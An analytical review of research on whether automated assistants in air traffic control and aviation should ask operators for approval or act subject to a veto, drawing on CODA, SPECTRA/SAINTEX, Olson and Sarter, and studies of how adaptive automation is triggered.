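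Pilots give a kind of consent in advance. Edwards AFB reports that their checklist includes making sure the system is on. Controllers could similarly approve certain types of automatic start at the beginning of a shift, when they have time to think about them.

The system has a good record. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight tests before entering service. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system had begun to recover the aircraft by the time he came round and helped to pull up. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98 per cent of such F-16 crashes.

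The number of saves depends partly on who is counting. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving F-22s, which use a different version of the system. Lockheed Martin considered only one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. A count of saves also leaves out unnecessary recoveries, which a designer would need to know about before copying the approach.

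The approach wouldn't work for most of CODA's tasks, because starting at the last moment would leave no time for a veto. The ground is also mapped, whereas the controller's plan often isn't recorded anywhere.

### What the models leave out

The comparison of requests and vetoes treats p and v as independent, but the same event can lower both. A difficult negotiation with the next sector may make an automatic handover unwanted and also keep the controller too busy to veto it. Suppose the controller is busy for one task in five, with p at 0.98 and v at 0.8 in quiet periods, and p at 0.83 and v at 0.3 in busy ones. The averages are still 0.95 and 0.7, but unwanted actions that nobody stops make up 2.7 per cent of all tasks, compared with 1.5 per cent if p and v were independent. If r stays at 0.2, the limit for E falls from 186 to about 105, so a designer who measured only the averages would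 allow automatic start for too many tasks.

Inagaki and Sheridan similarly assume that the computer's two monitoring errors are independent. Shared equipment can break this assumption. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed in January 2026, a former instructor pilot said in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS can't work if the mission computer fails, because it relies on that computer's data. In an air traffic system, an error in the flight data could likewise lead the assistant to start the wrong task and give the controller a convincing but wrong explanation for it.

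The formula also assumes, as Scerri and colleagues do, that the operator's answers are always correct. If the controller instead approved one in ten of the unwanted actions they gave an answer on, the limit in the normal case would rise from 186 to about 254, because asking would no longer offer full protection. Experiments that compare approving with vetoing can help show how often people make such mistakes.

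People also change their behaviour as they get used to a system, so v may fall over time if vetoes are rarely needed. Some Electric Elves users began arriving at meetings a minute or two early so their agents wouldn't treat them as late and postpone the meetings. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people scenarios involving AI assistants. Trust fell sharply after one case in which the assistant took more or less initiative than the person wanted, even if the result was correct, and it didn't always recover. The participants were judging scenarios, not doing demanding work, but the finding suggests k should include more than the effort of pressing a button.

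Finally, some of the disadvantages are very hard to estimate. *A Testbed for Investigating Task Allocation Strategies between Air Traffic Controllers and Automated Agents* (Schurr, Good and colleagues, 2010) describes a scheduler that divided work between a ground controller and a computer at a simulated Dallas/Fort Worth airport. It weighed the cost, quality and lateness of tasks against the disruption of reassigning them. Preliminary results from a small pilot study favoured this scheduler over a fixed rotation, but different weights could produce a different division of work.

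Designers can partly avoid this problem by calculating the limit first and then judging whether the harm from a mistake would clearly fall above or below it. If reading a notice takes one second of attention, a limit of 186 equals about three minutes. Correcting a wrong transponder code would probably take less than that, while a loss of separation is so serious that no realistic limit would justify automatic start. For tasks in between, a reasonable change in r or v could reverse the answer, so the designer would need measurements from working controllers before letting the assistant start them.

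## Do operators do better approving actions or vetoing them?

A controlled comparison of approval and veto would keep the operators, work and machine the same and change only what happens when an operator doesn't respond. The experiments closest to CODA's design also changed other things, such as how much work the machine did or whether anyone could overrule it. They still show where each arrangement causes problems for professional controllers and pilots.

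### Sharing conflicts with a machine

*Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) describes two experiments by a research group at the University of Valenciennes in France. Both used the SPECTRA simulation platform and the SAINTEX expert system, which detected conflicts between aircraft and could resolve the simple ones.

SAINTEX found conflicts by projecting each aircraft's path forward. It could resolve a conflict only if both aircraft were in level flight, and only by turning one of them. The researchers call the conflicts it could handle "shareable". SAINTEX calculated the turn and a deadline for sending it. If it was in charge of the conflict, it sent the instruction to the aircraft and later sent another to return it to its original heading.

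Each French sector has two controllers. The radar controller talks to pilots and resolves conflicts. The planning controller, whom Lemoine and colleagues call the "organic" controller, coordinates with neighbouring sectors and tries to keep the radar controller's workload manageable. SPECTRA V1 simulated only the radar controller's job, while SPECTRA V2 had a workstation for each controller.

| Mode | Who gives a conflict to SAINTEX | Who can change the allocation |
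|---|---|---|
| V1, explicit | The radar controller | The radar controller |
| V1, implicit | The computer, when task demands exceed a set maximum | Nobody |
| V2, explicit | The planning controller | The controllers |
| V2, assisted explicit | A planning program called PLAF | The planning controller |

In V1's explicit mode, the screen showed shareable conflicts in a special colour, and the flight strip showed the turn that SAINTEX would use. The controller accepted that turn by handing over the conflict. If the controller did nothing, the conflict stayed with the controller, as it would at CODA's proposal level. Unlike CODA at that level, SAINTEX displayed its solution without requiring an answer.

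The deadline also differed from CODA's commit point. It was the latest time at which the controller could hand over a conflict, because SAINTEX could not resolve it after that. A controller who was too busy to delegate in time therefore could not get help with that conflict.

In V1's implicit mode, the controller had no veto. The computer picked the shareable conflict with the nearest deadline, gave it to SAINTEX and displayed the solution. This is closer to level 7 of the ten-level scale, where the machine acts and then informs the human, than to level 6. V1 therefore compared delegation by the controller with delegation that the controller couldn't change.

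The assisted explicit mode in V2 is the closest of the four to automatic start. PLAF allocated the conflict, and the allocation stood unless a human changed it. That human was the planning controller, not the radar controller whose work was affected.

### Nine controllers on SPECTRA V1

Nine qualified controllers, all men, took part in the V1 experiment. Each had two hours of training in the explicit mode and then worked through one scenario without help, one in explicit mode and one in implicit mode. Lemoine and colleagues designed the scenarios to overload the controllers, with 40 to 50 aircraft an hour and about 20 conflicts in a large imaginary sector.

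Afterwards, the controllers rated their workload with the Task Load Index (TLX), a standard questionnaire that combines ratings of demands such as mental effort and time pressure. Eight of the nine rated the session without help highest. If all three sessions had been equally demanding, eight or more would have done so in only about one in a thousand experiments. Some kind of help was evidently better than none in traffic this heavy.

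Four controllers rated their workload lower in implicit mode, and four rated it lower in explicit mode. Lemoine and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explicit allocation increases workload, because the controller has to predict conflicts and decide who should handle each one, as well as resolve them. For half the controllers, something else outweighed this extra work. They may have found it easier to work with a division of tasks they had chosen themselves.

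The modes differed most clearly in safety, measured as near misses per conflict. The implicit mode, in which the machine starts by itself, had the best results. But safety was also better when SAINTEX handled a larger share of the conflicts, whichever mode was active, so the implicit mode may have been safer only because it gave SAINTEX more to do.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose there are 20 conflicts, SAINTEX resolves all of its own, and 30 per cent of the controller's end in a near miss. If SAINTEX has five conflicts, there are 4.5 near misses on average, or 22.5 per cent of all conflicts. If it has ten, there are three, or 15 per cent. The controller performs equally well in both cases, and who made the allocation doesn't affect the result. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to give SAINTEX the same number of conflicts in each mode.

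Practice could also have affected the results. Lemoine and colleagues list the sessions in the order unaided, explicit, implicit and don't mention rotating them, although they do for V2. If every controller followed that order, the controllers used the implicit mode last, when they knew the simulator best. But they had trained only in the explicit mode.

The controllers disliked the implicit mode, even though it produced the best safety results. They objected that they couldn't change the allocation when SAINTEX's solution wasn't the best one. A veto and a request for approval would have met this objection equally well. It is therefore a good argument against letting the system act without a veto, but it doesn't help to choose between CODA's two upper levels.

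V1 also had a timing problem that neither mode solved. If a controller had spare capacity, a shareable conflict stayed with the controller. If a conflict that SAINTEX couldn't resolve then appeared, the controller became overloaded but could no longer pass on the shareable conflict, because work on it had already started. An assistant that waits until the controller is busy may therefore be too late to take over such tasks. CODA's forecast is meant to prevent this, but it helps only if the controller answers the resulting offers before the workload peaks.

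Homola's NASA-affiliated study, *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels*, compared manual, interactive and fully automated conflict resolution at one, two and three times current traffic, and also reported safety benefits from automation. Full automation, like V1's implicit mode, differs from automated action that an operator can veto.

### Giving the veto to a less busy colleague

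In V2, Lemoine and colleagues moved the allocation decision away from the radar controller. Their planning program, PLAF, recorded when each of the controller's tasks could start, when it had to be finished, how long it would take, and whether SAINTEX could do it. PLAF then looked for groups of tasks that one person couldn't complete without overlap.

For example, a radar controller might have three conflicts that each need two minutes of work within the same four-minute period. If one was shareable, PLAF could give it to SAINTEX, leaving the controller just enough time for the other two. PLAF's method is more specific than CODA's switching rule, which is triggered by a high overall score without identifying which tasks overlap.

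PLAF's decisions appeared on a third screen between the two workstations. The screen showed about 30 minutes of traffic by time and altitude, with a red line between flights in conflict and a shaded zone for each period when PLAF predicted that the radar controller would be overloaded. The planning controller could use the screen to judge whether an allocation made sense and, if not, return the conflict to the radar controller.

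Three pairs of qualified controllers tested the arrangement over three weeks at France's East En-Route Control Centre. The scenarios used parts of real traffic, with nine sectors merged into one and about 60 aircraft an hour. Each pair worked without help, in explicit mode and in assisted explicit mode. The researchers varied the order and matched each mode with a different scenario for each pair, so that an easy scenario wouldn't always favour the same mode. The members of each pair also swapped roles.

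This design could have allowed a fairly direct comparison of human allocation with allocation subject to a veto. However, the first results are the controllers' questionnaire answers, without workload scores or near-miss counts for each mode. They help explain how the controllers used the veto, but not which mode worked better.

All the radar controllers preferred the planning controller to allocate conflicts to SAINTEX. They reasoned that the planning controller had more information, got it earlier and perhaps had more time. They also respected their colleague's decisions and left the delegated conflicts to SAINTEX. Lemoine and colleagues contrast this with V1, where controllers had no colleague to supervise and correct the machine.

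If the planning controller is less busy than the radar controller, letting them approve or veto actions could reduce both unanswered requests and missed vetoes. But the planning controller may not know why the radar controller is delaying an instruction, and the two would have to agree on who responds to a notice. The arrangement has no advantage in a sector with one controller or when both are busy.

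The planning controllers seem to have checked SAINTEX's solutions before handing over conflicts. They said they handed one over if the solution would resolve it without creating another and the radar controller was overloaded. Two thirds of them used PLAF's display, which was on a separate screen, to find conflicts and see whether traffic was increasing. Only one in three radar controllers took the time to look at it and learn which conflicts were shareable.

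Delegation also didn't free the radar controllers from monitoring. They let SAINTEX handle about a third of the traffic but kept checking it, as they already did with other automatic systems. This was wise, because SAINTEX didn't account for weather, military zones, aircraft faults or pilots' behaviour, but the checking meant that delegation saved less than a third of their work.

The controllers also often accepted that SAINTEX should handle a conflict but would have liked to change when it sent the instruction or how it resolved the conflict, which neither approval nor veto allows. SAINTEX's turns made flights longer than necessary and wasted fuel. A controller who can only accept or reject a solution must either tolerate that waste or take back the work. CODA could let controllers adjust a task before the assistant starts it, for example by delaying a code change for two minutes, though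 each adjustment would take some of the attention that delegation was meant to save.

The simulation differed from real control work in ways that may have affected the controllers' checking. They had no radio or telephone conversations, and they complained that they no longer overheard information they would normally remember. They also found it harder to detect conflicts, because each simplified route had only two beacons (navigation points) and they couldn't compare times at points in between. This would also make it harder to tell whether the machine had found the right conflict. The controllers said such a tool would be useless in the traffic of the time, because giving it tasks would leave them with too little to do.

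### Pilots who approved without noticing the problem

The case for approval rests on the assumption that people examine an action before agreeing to it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances, and each descent contained a different conflict to discover. Here "conflict" means a clash between goals or between an instruction and its execution, not two aircraft getting too close.

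Some conflicts were in the clearance itself. A clearance might tell the pilot to slow down and also to reach a lower altitude by a certain point, which the aircraft could do only at a higher speed. In other cases the clearance was sound, but the automation carried it out inappropriately. For example, the flight computer might enter a shorter route correctly but delete an altitude limit that still applied.

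The pilots often failed to detect these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so didn't intervene. They were particularly bad at detecting conflicts in how the automation carried out a clearance, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame both poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

This pattern makes sense if people check an action by looking for the result they asked for. A pilot who requested a shorter route will notice if it doesn't appear, but has no particular reason to look at an altitude limit further down the list, and so can miss an unwanted change to it even though the screen shows it.

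Olson's (1999) doctoral dissertation on the same problem, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, concludes that such pilots failed to make informed and accurate decisions about the machine's proposed actions. They consented in a legal or procedural sense, because they could refuse, but their consent didn't work as a safety check.

In the earlier paper *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) explain that a survey led them to study conflicts in implementation, which previous research hadn't examined. They also compared text with graphic displays. How a system presents an action matters because a pilot can't compare the action with a clearance if the action's effects are hard to see.

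CODA's explanations only partly address this problem, because none of their five questions covers what else the action will change. If a handover also updates the flight's planned altitude, a notice that reads only "prepare handover" can lead the operator to make the same kind of mistake the pilots made. The notice could list every record the assistant will alter and every message it will send, starting with any that the task's name doesn't imply.

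The experiment is also limited evidence about approval in daily work. Every descent contained a conflict, so the pilots had eight chances to become suspicious. Bad proposals are usually rare in service, so complacency could make detection worse there. The pilots' automation was more complex than a transponder-code change, which has fewer hidden effects. All the pilots worked under management by consent, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have done better with a veto.

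### Would a veto have caught more errors?

An operator has to recognise a bad action before either refusing or vetoing it. Let d be the chance that the operator recognises the problem after seeing the action, and s the chance of then vetoing it in time. As before, r is the chance that a request gets no answer. A bad action then gets through with these probabilities:

- With a veto: 1 − d × s
- With a request: (1 − r) × (1 − d)

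If d is 0.6, s is 0.8 and r is 0.2, bad actions get through 52 per cent of the time with a veto and 32 per cent with a request. The request does better because the operator can take longer to decide and because an unanswered request leads to no action.

In this model, requesting approval never lets more bad actions through than offering a veto, as long as d is the same in both cases. The failure rate with a veto is at least 1 − d, because some operators who recognise the problem respond too late. With a request it is at most 1 − d, because some bad proposals get no answer. Poor detection alone, as in Olson and Sarter's experiment, is therefore no reason to replace approval with a veto. A pilot who overlooks a deleted altitude limit before pressing "accept" would probably overlook it during a countdown too.

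Approval can become the weaker protection if the request makes people check less carefully. This could happen because a request stays on the screen until someone deals with it, and pressing "confirm" may be the quickest way to clear it. With the values above, approval loses its advantage if the chance of recognising a bad proposal falls from 60 per cent to below 35 per cent. But people can also learn to ignore notices that need no response, which would lower d for vetoes. To find out which habit is worse, an experiment would have to include the same bad actions in both arrangements and count how many of those actions people stop.

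When operators are very busy, requiring approval can prevent errors even if nobody checks the requests, because unapproved actions are not carried out. If half of all requests go unanswered, for good and bad proposals alike, at least half of the bad ones do no harm, but the operator also loses half the help. Counting only errors would therefore make approval look better than it is, while counting only completed tasks would favour the veto.

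### CODA's simulation in Madrid

CODA tested its prototype with four participants at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. At the low setting the AI needed their approval, while at the high setting it assigned tasks automatically and they could reclaim them. Unlike the controllers in SPECTRA V2, the participants spoke to simulated pilots. A yellow circle marked each flight that the AI was managing.

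Bonelli describes three traffic patterns: one with a gradual increase, one with a decrease, and one with two sharp peaks and moderate traffic between them. These patterns would suit a comparison of approval and automatic assignment. When traffic builds up slowly, a controller has time to answer offers before the work becomes urgent. In a sudden burst, the offers arrive together with the work, so more of them are likely to go unanswered. But the controller also has less time to notice a wrongly assigned flight.

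The published summary doesn't separate the results by setting or traffic pattern. It reports these effects of the system as a whole:

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Vigilance and awareness of the traffic | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Safety in normal conditions | Maintained |
| Conflicts in peak traffic | Measurably reduced |
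| Operational efficiency | Slightly improved |
| Cost efficiency and traffic throughput | No measurable change |

Bonelli says workload didn't fall because the controllers were still learning to use the system and had to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. Practice might solve the first problem, but the second is part of delegating flights. SPECTRA's radar controllers also kept checking SAINTEX, while the Delft controllers reported paying less attention to delegated flights. Controllers who stop monitoring a delegated flight save effort, but their ability to veto or reclaim becomes much less useful.

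CODA's announcement of its final validation report is more positive, claiming improvements in workload, stress and fatigue. The announcement also covers a workshop and a smaller simulation, so the improvements could come from those rather than the Madrid exercise. Bonelli's more cautious result is the relevant one for the Madrid exercise, which tested the complete system, and CODA is not good evidence that adaptive delegation reduces workload.

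The reduction in conflicts is the most important reported benefit, but a second controller played the AI, so two trained people shared traffic that one would otherwise have handled alone. That could reduce conflicts at peak times even if the method of choosing flights was poor. The simulation may show what a highly capable assistant could contribute, but an actual AI system might miss conflicts that a human colleague would notice.

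CODA's *Exploratory Research Plan* (2024) provided for reference and solution scenarios in this exercise, which usually means working without the new system and then with it. Comparing the two can show whether CODA helps, but determining how proactive the assistant should be would require separate results for the low and high settings.

Even with those results, four controllers would be too few for a firm answer. If the settings made no difference, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all four would do better in the same one. A large and consistent difference in response times or missed errors could justify a bigger experiment, but not putting one of the settings into service.

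The low setting also had favourable conditions, because the prototype offered flights so early that a controller could have up to three minutes to answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about requests that a controller must answer within seconds. They do suggest that approval would be more practical if forecasts were accurate enough for the assistant to ask before the controller becomes busy.

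Above all, the simulation delegated whole flights, including keeping them separated, whereas the 2026 specification delegates only non-critical tasks. Veyrié and colleagues expect their design to reduce routine work, but they don't claim a demonstrated gain in capacity. An assistant that changes transponder codes can help prevent conflicts only by giving the controller more time to do so, and the effect may be much smaller than that of a second controller taking over part of the traffic.

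Monitoring should also be easier when the assistant handles a short task instead of a flight's entire trip through the sector, so workload might fall more than it did in Madrid. But it might stay about the same, because delegating a code change saves so little effort.

### Where each arrangement has the advantage

The case for approval is stronger when a wrong action would be hard to correct and the operator has time to examine it. If the operator misses a request, the work stays undone, which someone can still notice, whereas missing the chance to veto a wrong action leaves the mistake in place. The experiments don't show that operators who approve actions catch more errors. The case for approval rests on what happens when the operator doesn't respond, and it assumes that people check requests at least as carefully as notices.

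A veto works better when the operator would agree to nearly every action and delay is the main risk. In SPECTRA V1, a controller who delegated too late lost SAINTEX's help, and the mode that didn't wait for a human had the best safety results. A machine that starts automatically but leaves controllers time to stop it could keep much of this benefit and still address their main complaint. But V1's automatic mode had no veto and probably assigned more conflicts to the machine, so its safety results can't show how well automatic starts with a veto would work.

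Neither arrangement is clearly better for workload. Approval gives operators more decisions to make, while automatic action gives them more to monitor. V1's controllers split evenly between its two modes, and workload did not change significantly in the Madrid exercise, which tested a system that used both approval and automatic assignment.

Whether operators really check what they approve seems to depend more on their situation than on a confirmation button. SPECTRA's planning controllers had half an hour of forecast traffic to work with, a colleague to handle the immediate conflicts and a clear idea of what a good solution should achieve. The Boeing pilots had to judge complicated changes during a descent, sometimes under time pressure and with poor feedback. A controller with several CODA proposals waiting at a traffic peak is in a position more like the pilots'. An earlier request that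 lists all of a proposal's effects would probably help that controller more than another confirmation button.

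## Who should decide when the level changes?

A veto stops one task but leaves the assistant as proactive as before, so the next eligible task may bring another notice. To change how proactive the assistant is, the operator can choose a different level, or the system can either suggest one and wait for agreement or impose it. CODA mostly imposes changes when thresholds are crossed, although the controller can return to the manual level.

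An operator who manages the level has to notice the need for help, decide how much to accept and make the change, often when they are busiest. If the system changes the level instead, the operator may be surprised by what the assistant does next. A drop in level can be harder to notice than a rise, which produces unexpected but visible notices. For example, a controller used to the assistant taking code changes may not realise that the next one is waiting for confirmation.

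### The work of asking for help

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments with 40 students each. Participants tracked a moving target with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level and watched gauges for failures that the automation had not corrected. Only the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control.

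In the first experiment, the switches depended on the participant's electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. In the second, participants pressed the space bar whenever they wanted the computer to do the tracking for 10 seconds.

Each experiment also had a "yoked" group, in which each person received the same schedule of switches as someone in the main group but had no influence over it. Both groups therefore had the same amount of automation at the same times, so comparing them isolates the effect of controlling the switches. The table gives the averages for the 36 participants analysed in each experiment.

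| Measure | EEG controls switching | Yoked to EEG group | Participant controls switching | Yoked to participant group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Error in the fuel task | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Failures detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Display values recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |

Participants who controlled the switching rated their workload 21 per cent higher than their yoked partners did and made 43 per cent larger errors in the fuel task, both statistically significant differences. Bailey and colleagues argue that deciding when to automate had become an extra task, because participants had to monitor their own performance as well as everything else. In a direct comparison of the two main groups, only workload differed significantly, and it was higher in the group that controlled the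 switching.

This is good evidence that managing automation takes effort, but the experiment made it unusually laborious. Each press turned on automatic tracking for only 10 seconds, so a participant who wanted a minute of it had to press six times. If a controller needs 10 seconds of attention to choose a level and the assistant then saves 4 seconds a minute, the controller recovers that time after two and a half minutes. Choosing a level is therefore reasonable for a traffic peak but not worthwhile for a 10-second lull.

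Participants who switched more often tracked less accurately, and the number of switches accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in tracking error. This doesn't show that switching caused the errors, since people who were struggling had more reason to switch. The analysis also seems to have counted each person's three trials as separate observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

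The yoked participants did well even though the switches followed someone else's needs. Unexpected changes seem to have bothered them little, perhaps because a tracking task requires no planning that a sudden change could upset. Such a change is more disruptive for a controller who has planned the next five minutes around a certain division of work.

Operators may also be slow to ask for help. Bailey and colleagues cite research by Lee and Moray and by Riley in which people strongly preferred to keep manual control even when they could automate a task. If controllers behave the same way, an assistant that waits for them to raise the level will sometimes stay idle through a peak.

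### A suggestion instead of an order

A system can detect that an operator needs help and still let the operator decide whether to accept it. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) compared this arrangement with imposed changes. Forty students with no experience of the task worked on a simplified air traffic display while monitoring a gauge. When a student's gauge performance indicated a high workload, the computer suggested a change in some of that student's trials and made the change itself in others.

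During the automated periods, participants performed significantly better on the air traffic task when the computer had suggested the change. Clamann had expected that having to accept a suggestion would burden participants when the automation supported analysis or decisions, but found no sign of this.

Suggested automation starts only if the operator accepts it. People may have accepted when they were ready to use the help, whereas imposed changes came whether they were ready or not. The automated periods in the two trials may therefore have differed in more than who made the final decision. For a designer, this readiness may be a real advantage of asking, but the result leaves out periods when someone needed help and turned down or overlooked the offer.

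In an earlier experiment, Kaber and Riley (1999) used the same kind of gauge to trigger changes. Operators improved on both the main task and the monitoring task, according to Bailey and colleagues. Adaptive help can evidently work in this kind of laboratory task, and Clamann's result suggests that it can still work when the system asks first.

### Setting the terms in advance

Operators could avoid many decisions at busy times by making them earlier. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed this idea as delegation, modelled on how a supervisor gives work to a subordinate. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes it in terms of three things the operator can set:

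- how broad the task is, from a complete mission down to a single step
- how much authority the automation has over it
- which resources it may use

Miller's example is an uncrewed aircraft that has to photograph a target. The operator can use an interface called Playbook to order the whole mission and let the software plan it, or to order each leg of the route separately. Miller proposes seven degrees of authority for each task, four of which have rough counterparts in CODA.

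| Authority | What the automation may do | Nearest CODA counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting | |
| Inform | Decide, act and report, with no override | |
| Override | Act unless the operator steps in | Automatic-start level |
| Approval | Plan, then act once the operator approves | Proposal level |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan; the operator decides and assigns the work | Recommended arrival route |
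| Monitor | Watch the operator's work and comment on it | Manual level |
| None | Nothing | |

The automation's degree of authority can vary within one mission. It might need approval to launch an aircraft, have full authority over the flight to the target and only recommend how to take the photograph. At the start of a shift, a controller could similarly allow code changes to start automatically but require approval for handover preparation. The resource setting could limit how many tasks the assistant holds at once.

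Delegation lets operators do the work of managing automation at a quieter time, and it reduces surprise because they have set the terms. They must also anticipate situations that may not arise for hours. A controller who allows automatic code changes at 8 a.m. may have forgotten by noon, or may by then be working a sector with a congested frequency. Miller's scheme lets operators revise the settings during a mission, but this brings back some of the work that delegation was meant to remove.

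Miller's paper proposes a design and leaves testing its effects to later experiments. More choice doesn't always improve performance. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people supervising uncrewed vehicles choose how much explanation they received with automated advice. People used the advice more accurately when they received more explanation, but letting them choose the amount was no better than a fixed setting. A sensible default may therefore help a busy controller as much as a choice of settings.

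### Traffic and task load

If the system changes the level, it needs a trigger. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) group triggers by source: the operator, the system, the environment, the task or mission, and time or place. CODA uses three of these sources, since it measures traffic, routine tasks and the controller's mental state.

Traffic is the easiest trigger to measure and explain. In a 1997 experiment, Hilburn and colleagues tested a tool that calculated flight paths, detected conflicts and suggested solutions. Experienced controllers handled arrivals without the tool, with it all the time, or with it only in heavy traffic. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) reports that workload rose least when the tool came on only in heavy traffic.

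In related work on adaptive decision aids, Hilburn found that controllers' pupils, which widen with mental effort, were about the same size in heavy traffic whether automation was always on or always off. He suggests the measurement may have reached a ceiling. That possibility is a reason to be careful with physiological triggers, because a signal at its maximum can't show whether help is working.

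With a traffic trigger, controllers can see on their own screens why the level changed. The trigger's weakness is that the same traffic can be easy for one controller and hard for another, or hard for the same controller at the end of a night shift.

### Measured performance

A fall in performance is more direct evidence that a person needs help. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes adaptive automation as support given only when a person's performance is in jeopardy. But some of the damage may be done by then, and nobody wants to wait for mistakes in a controller's main task.

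Researchers therefore often measure performance on a less important task. Kaber and colleagues gave 40 students a simplified radar display with aircraft flying towards an airport at its centre. The students had to find each aircraft through a small movable window, open a communication link and issue a clearance before the aircraft arrived or collided with another. Their less important task was to keep the pointer of a gauge on a second screen within its green range.

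If a participant's gauge performance fell one standard deviation below their average in training, an experimenter secretly switched on automated help with the radar task. When performance rose to one standard deviation above the average, the experimenter switched it off. Participants got no warning. Each of four groups had help with a different stage of the work, and a fifth had none:

- For information acquisition, the computer moved the window and could lock it onto an aircraft.
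- For information analysis, a table listed each aircraft's speed, distance and possible collisions.
- For decision-making, a table ranked the aircraft by priority.
- For action implementation, the computer issued the clearance as soon as the link was open.

Help with action implementation had the best results. Participants who received it appeared to clear more aircraft during automated periods than the other groups, though the difference was only marginally significant. In the second trial, they also did better during manual periods than people who never had help. During automated periods, participants did significantly better on the gauge task with help in acquisition or implementation than with help in analysis.

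Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt more easily to changes in automation when it handles sensory and manual steps than when it handles analysis and decisions. Clamann likewise found better performance with automated acquisition than with automated decision-making. This favours CODA's choice of tasks, since a code change mostly involves carrying out a simple action. But the evidence is modest, because each group had eight students, the analysis and decision groups had six aircraft on the screen instead of five, and overall workload ratings didn't differ between the groups.

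The analysis group also revealed a fault in the trigger. The table seems to have absorbed so much attention that participants did worse on the gauge when the help was on. But the rule switched the help off only when gauge performance became better than average, so a participant distracted by the table was likely to keep it. CODA's task index could have the opposite problem, with successful help lowering the score until the help stops. In both cases, the help changes the measure used to decide whether the operator needs it.

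### The quality of decisions

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried to detect problems earlier by looking at the decisions that cause them. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* that busy controllers sometimes solve one conflict in a way that creates another. They call this a "self-complicating" decision because it adds to the controller's later workload.

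Before and after each instruction, their software counts the pairs of aircraft that will come within five nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. Because some conflicts can't be solved without creating others, it also calculates the count for four alternatives, turning either aircraft left or right. It records a self-complicating decision if the controller's instruction increased the count by more than the best alternative would have.

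The system began to suggest solutions to conflicts after one, two or three such decisions, depending on the threshold. It made suggestions for 30 seconds, and participants had 15 seconds to respond to each one. The system thus imposed the change of level, but participants could reject individual suggestions.

Eighteen students and staff took part, none of them professional controllers, and the researchers excluded two for poor performance. Each participant handled the same traffic without support and at each of the three thresholds. The researchers rotated the map each time so that participants wouldn't recognise it. The simulation ran at twice normal speed and included nine conflicts.

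At the lowest threshold, the support was on for 24 per cent of the time. Participants created about eight extra conflicts on average at this threshold, more at the higher thresholds and most without support. When the computer handled the traffic alone, there were three. The lowest threshold led to fewer short-term conflict alerts than any other condition and fewer heading changes than working without support. The only loss of separation happened at this threshold, after a participant had rejected a suggestion.

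Participants accepted about 85 per cent of the suggestions, but many complained that the system interfered with their plans. Some had deliberately put two aircraft on conflicting paths to solve a more urgent problem, intending to turn one again later. The software evaluated each instruction as if it were final, so it classed the first step of a sensible plan as a mistake and offered unwanted help.

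Workload did not improve significantly. Mental demand was slightly lower at the two lower thresholds, but higher effort and frustration largely offset this. IJtsma and colleagues say in their abstract that more support reduced acceptance, though the drop in ratings was small and not statistically significant. They report no significance test for the rise in frustration. The complaints show what went wrong more clearly than the ratings do.

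They conclude that adaptive support for decisions is problematic unless software can infer a person's intentions better. They expect the problem to be worse with professionals, who probably have more elaborate plans. They suggest either letting the controller choose the level of support or having the software help with information and leave all decisions to the controller. For example, a display could plot how close each pair of aircraft will come and how soon, without recommending a turn.

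Kaber and colleagues' participants did worst on the gauge when they had help analysing information, which seems to contradict this. But that help was a table that listed the aircraft in random order and appeared and disappeared without warning. A permanent display that shows conflicts at a glance would take less reading and wouldn't need a trigger. The Delft experiment didn't test such a display, so it supports the argument against interfering with decisions more strongly than it supports the alternative.

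CODA's assistant avoids the worst of this problem because it takes no part in resolving conflicts, though it too can mistake a deliberate delay for an oversight.

### Signals from the body

Physiological signals can reveal effort that produces no visible action. A controller may sit still for a minute while working out a difficult sequence, and a workstation log would not record that effort. The system that Bailey and colleagues used calculated an engagement index by dividing the power of beta brain waves, which go with alertness, by the combined power of the slower alpha and theta waves. It updated the index every two seconds from the last 20 seconds of data and used the participant's own average from a practice session as the baseline.

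According to Bailey and colleagues, people in several earlier studies tracked a target more accurately with this kind of system. In their own experiment, they found no significant advantage in tracking, fuel management, failure detection or workload over the yoked group, whose switches followed somebody else's brain activity. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

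Switching based on participants' own EEG may have helped those whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to trust automation too readily. In the yoked group, these participants recalled only about 55 per cent of the display values, compared with 73 per cent for the others. This gap largely disappeared when participants' own EEG controlled the switches. The finding fits the idea that well-timed manual work keeps complacent people involved, but it comes from one statistical interaction among many measures.

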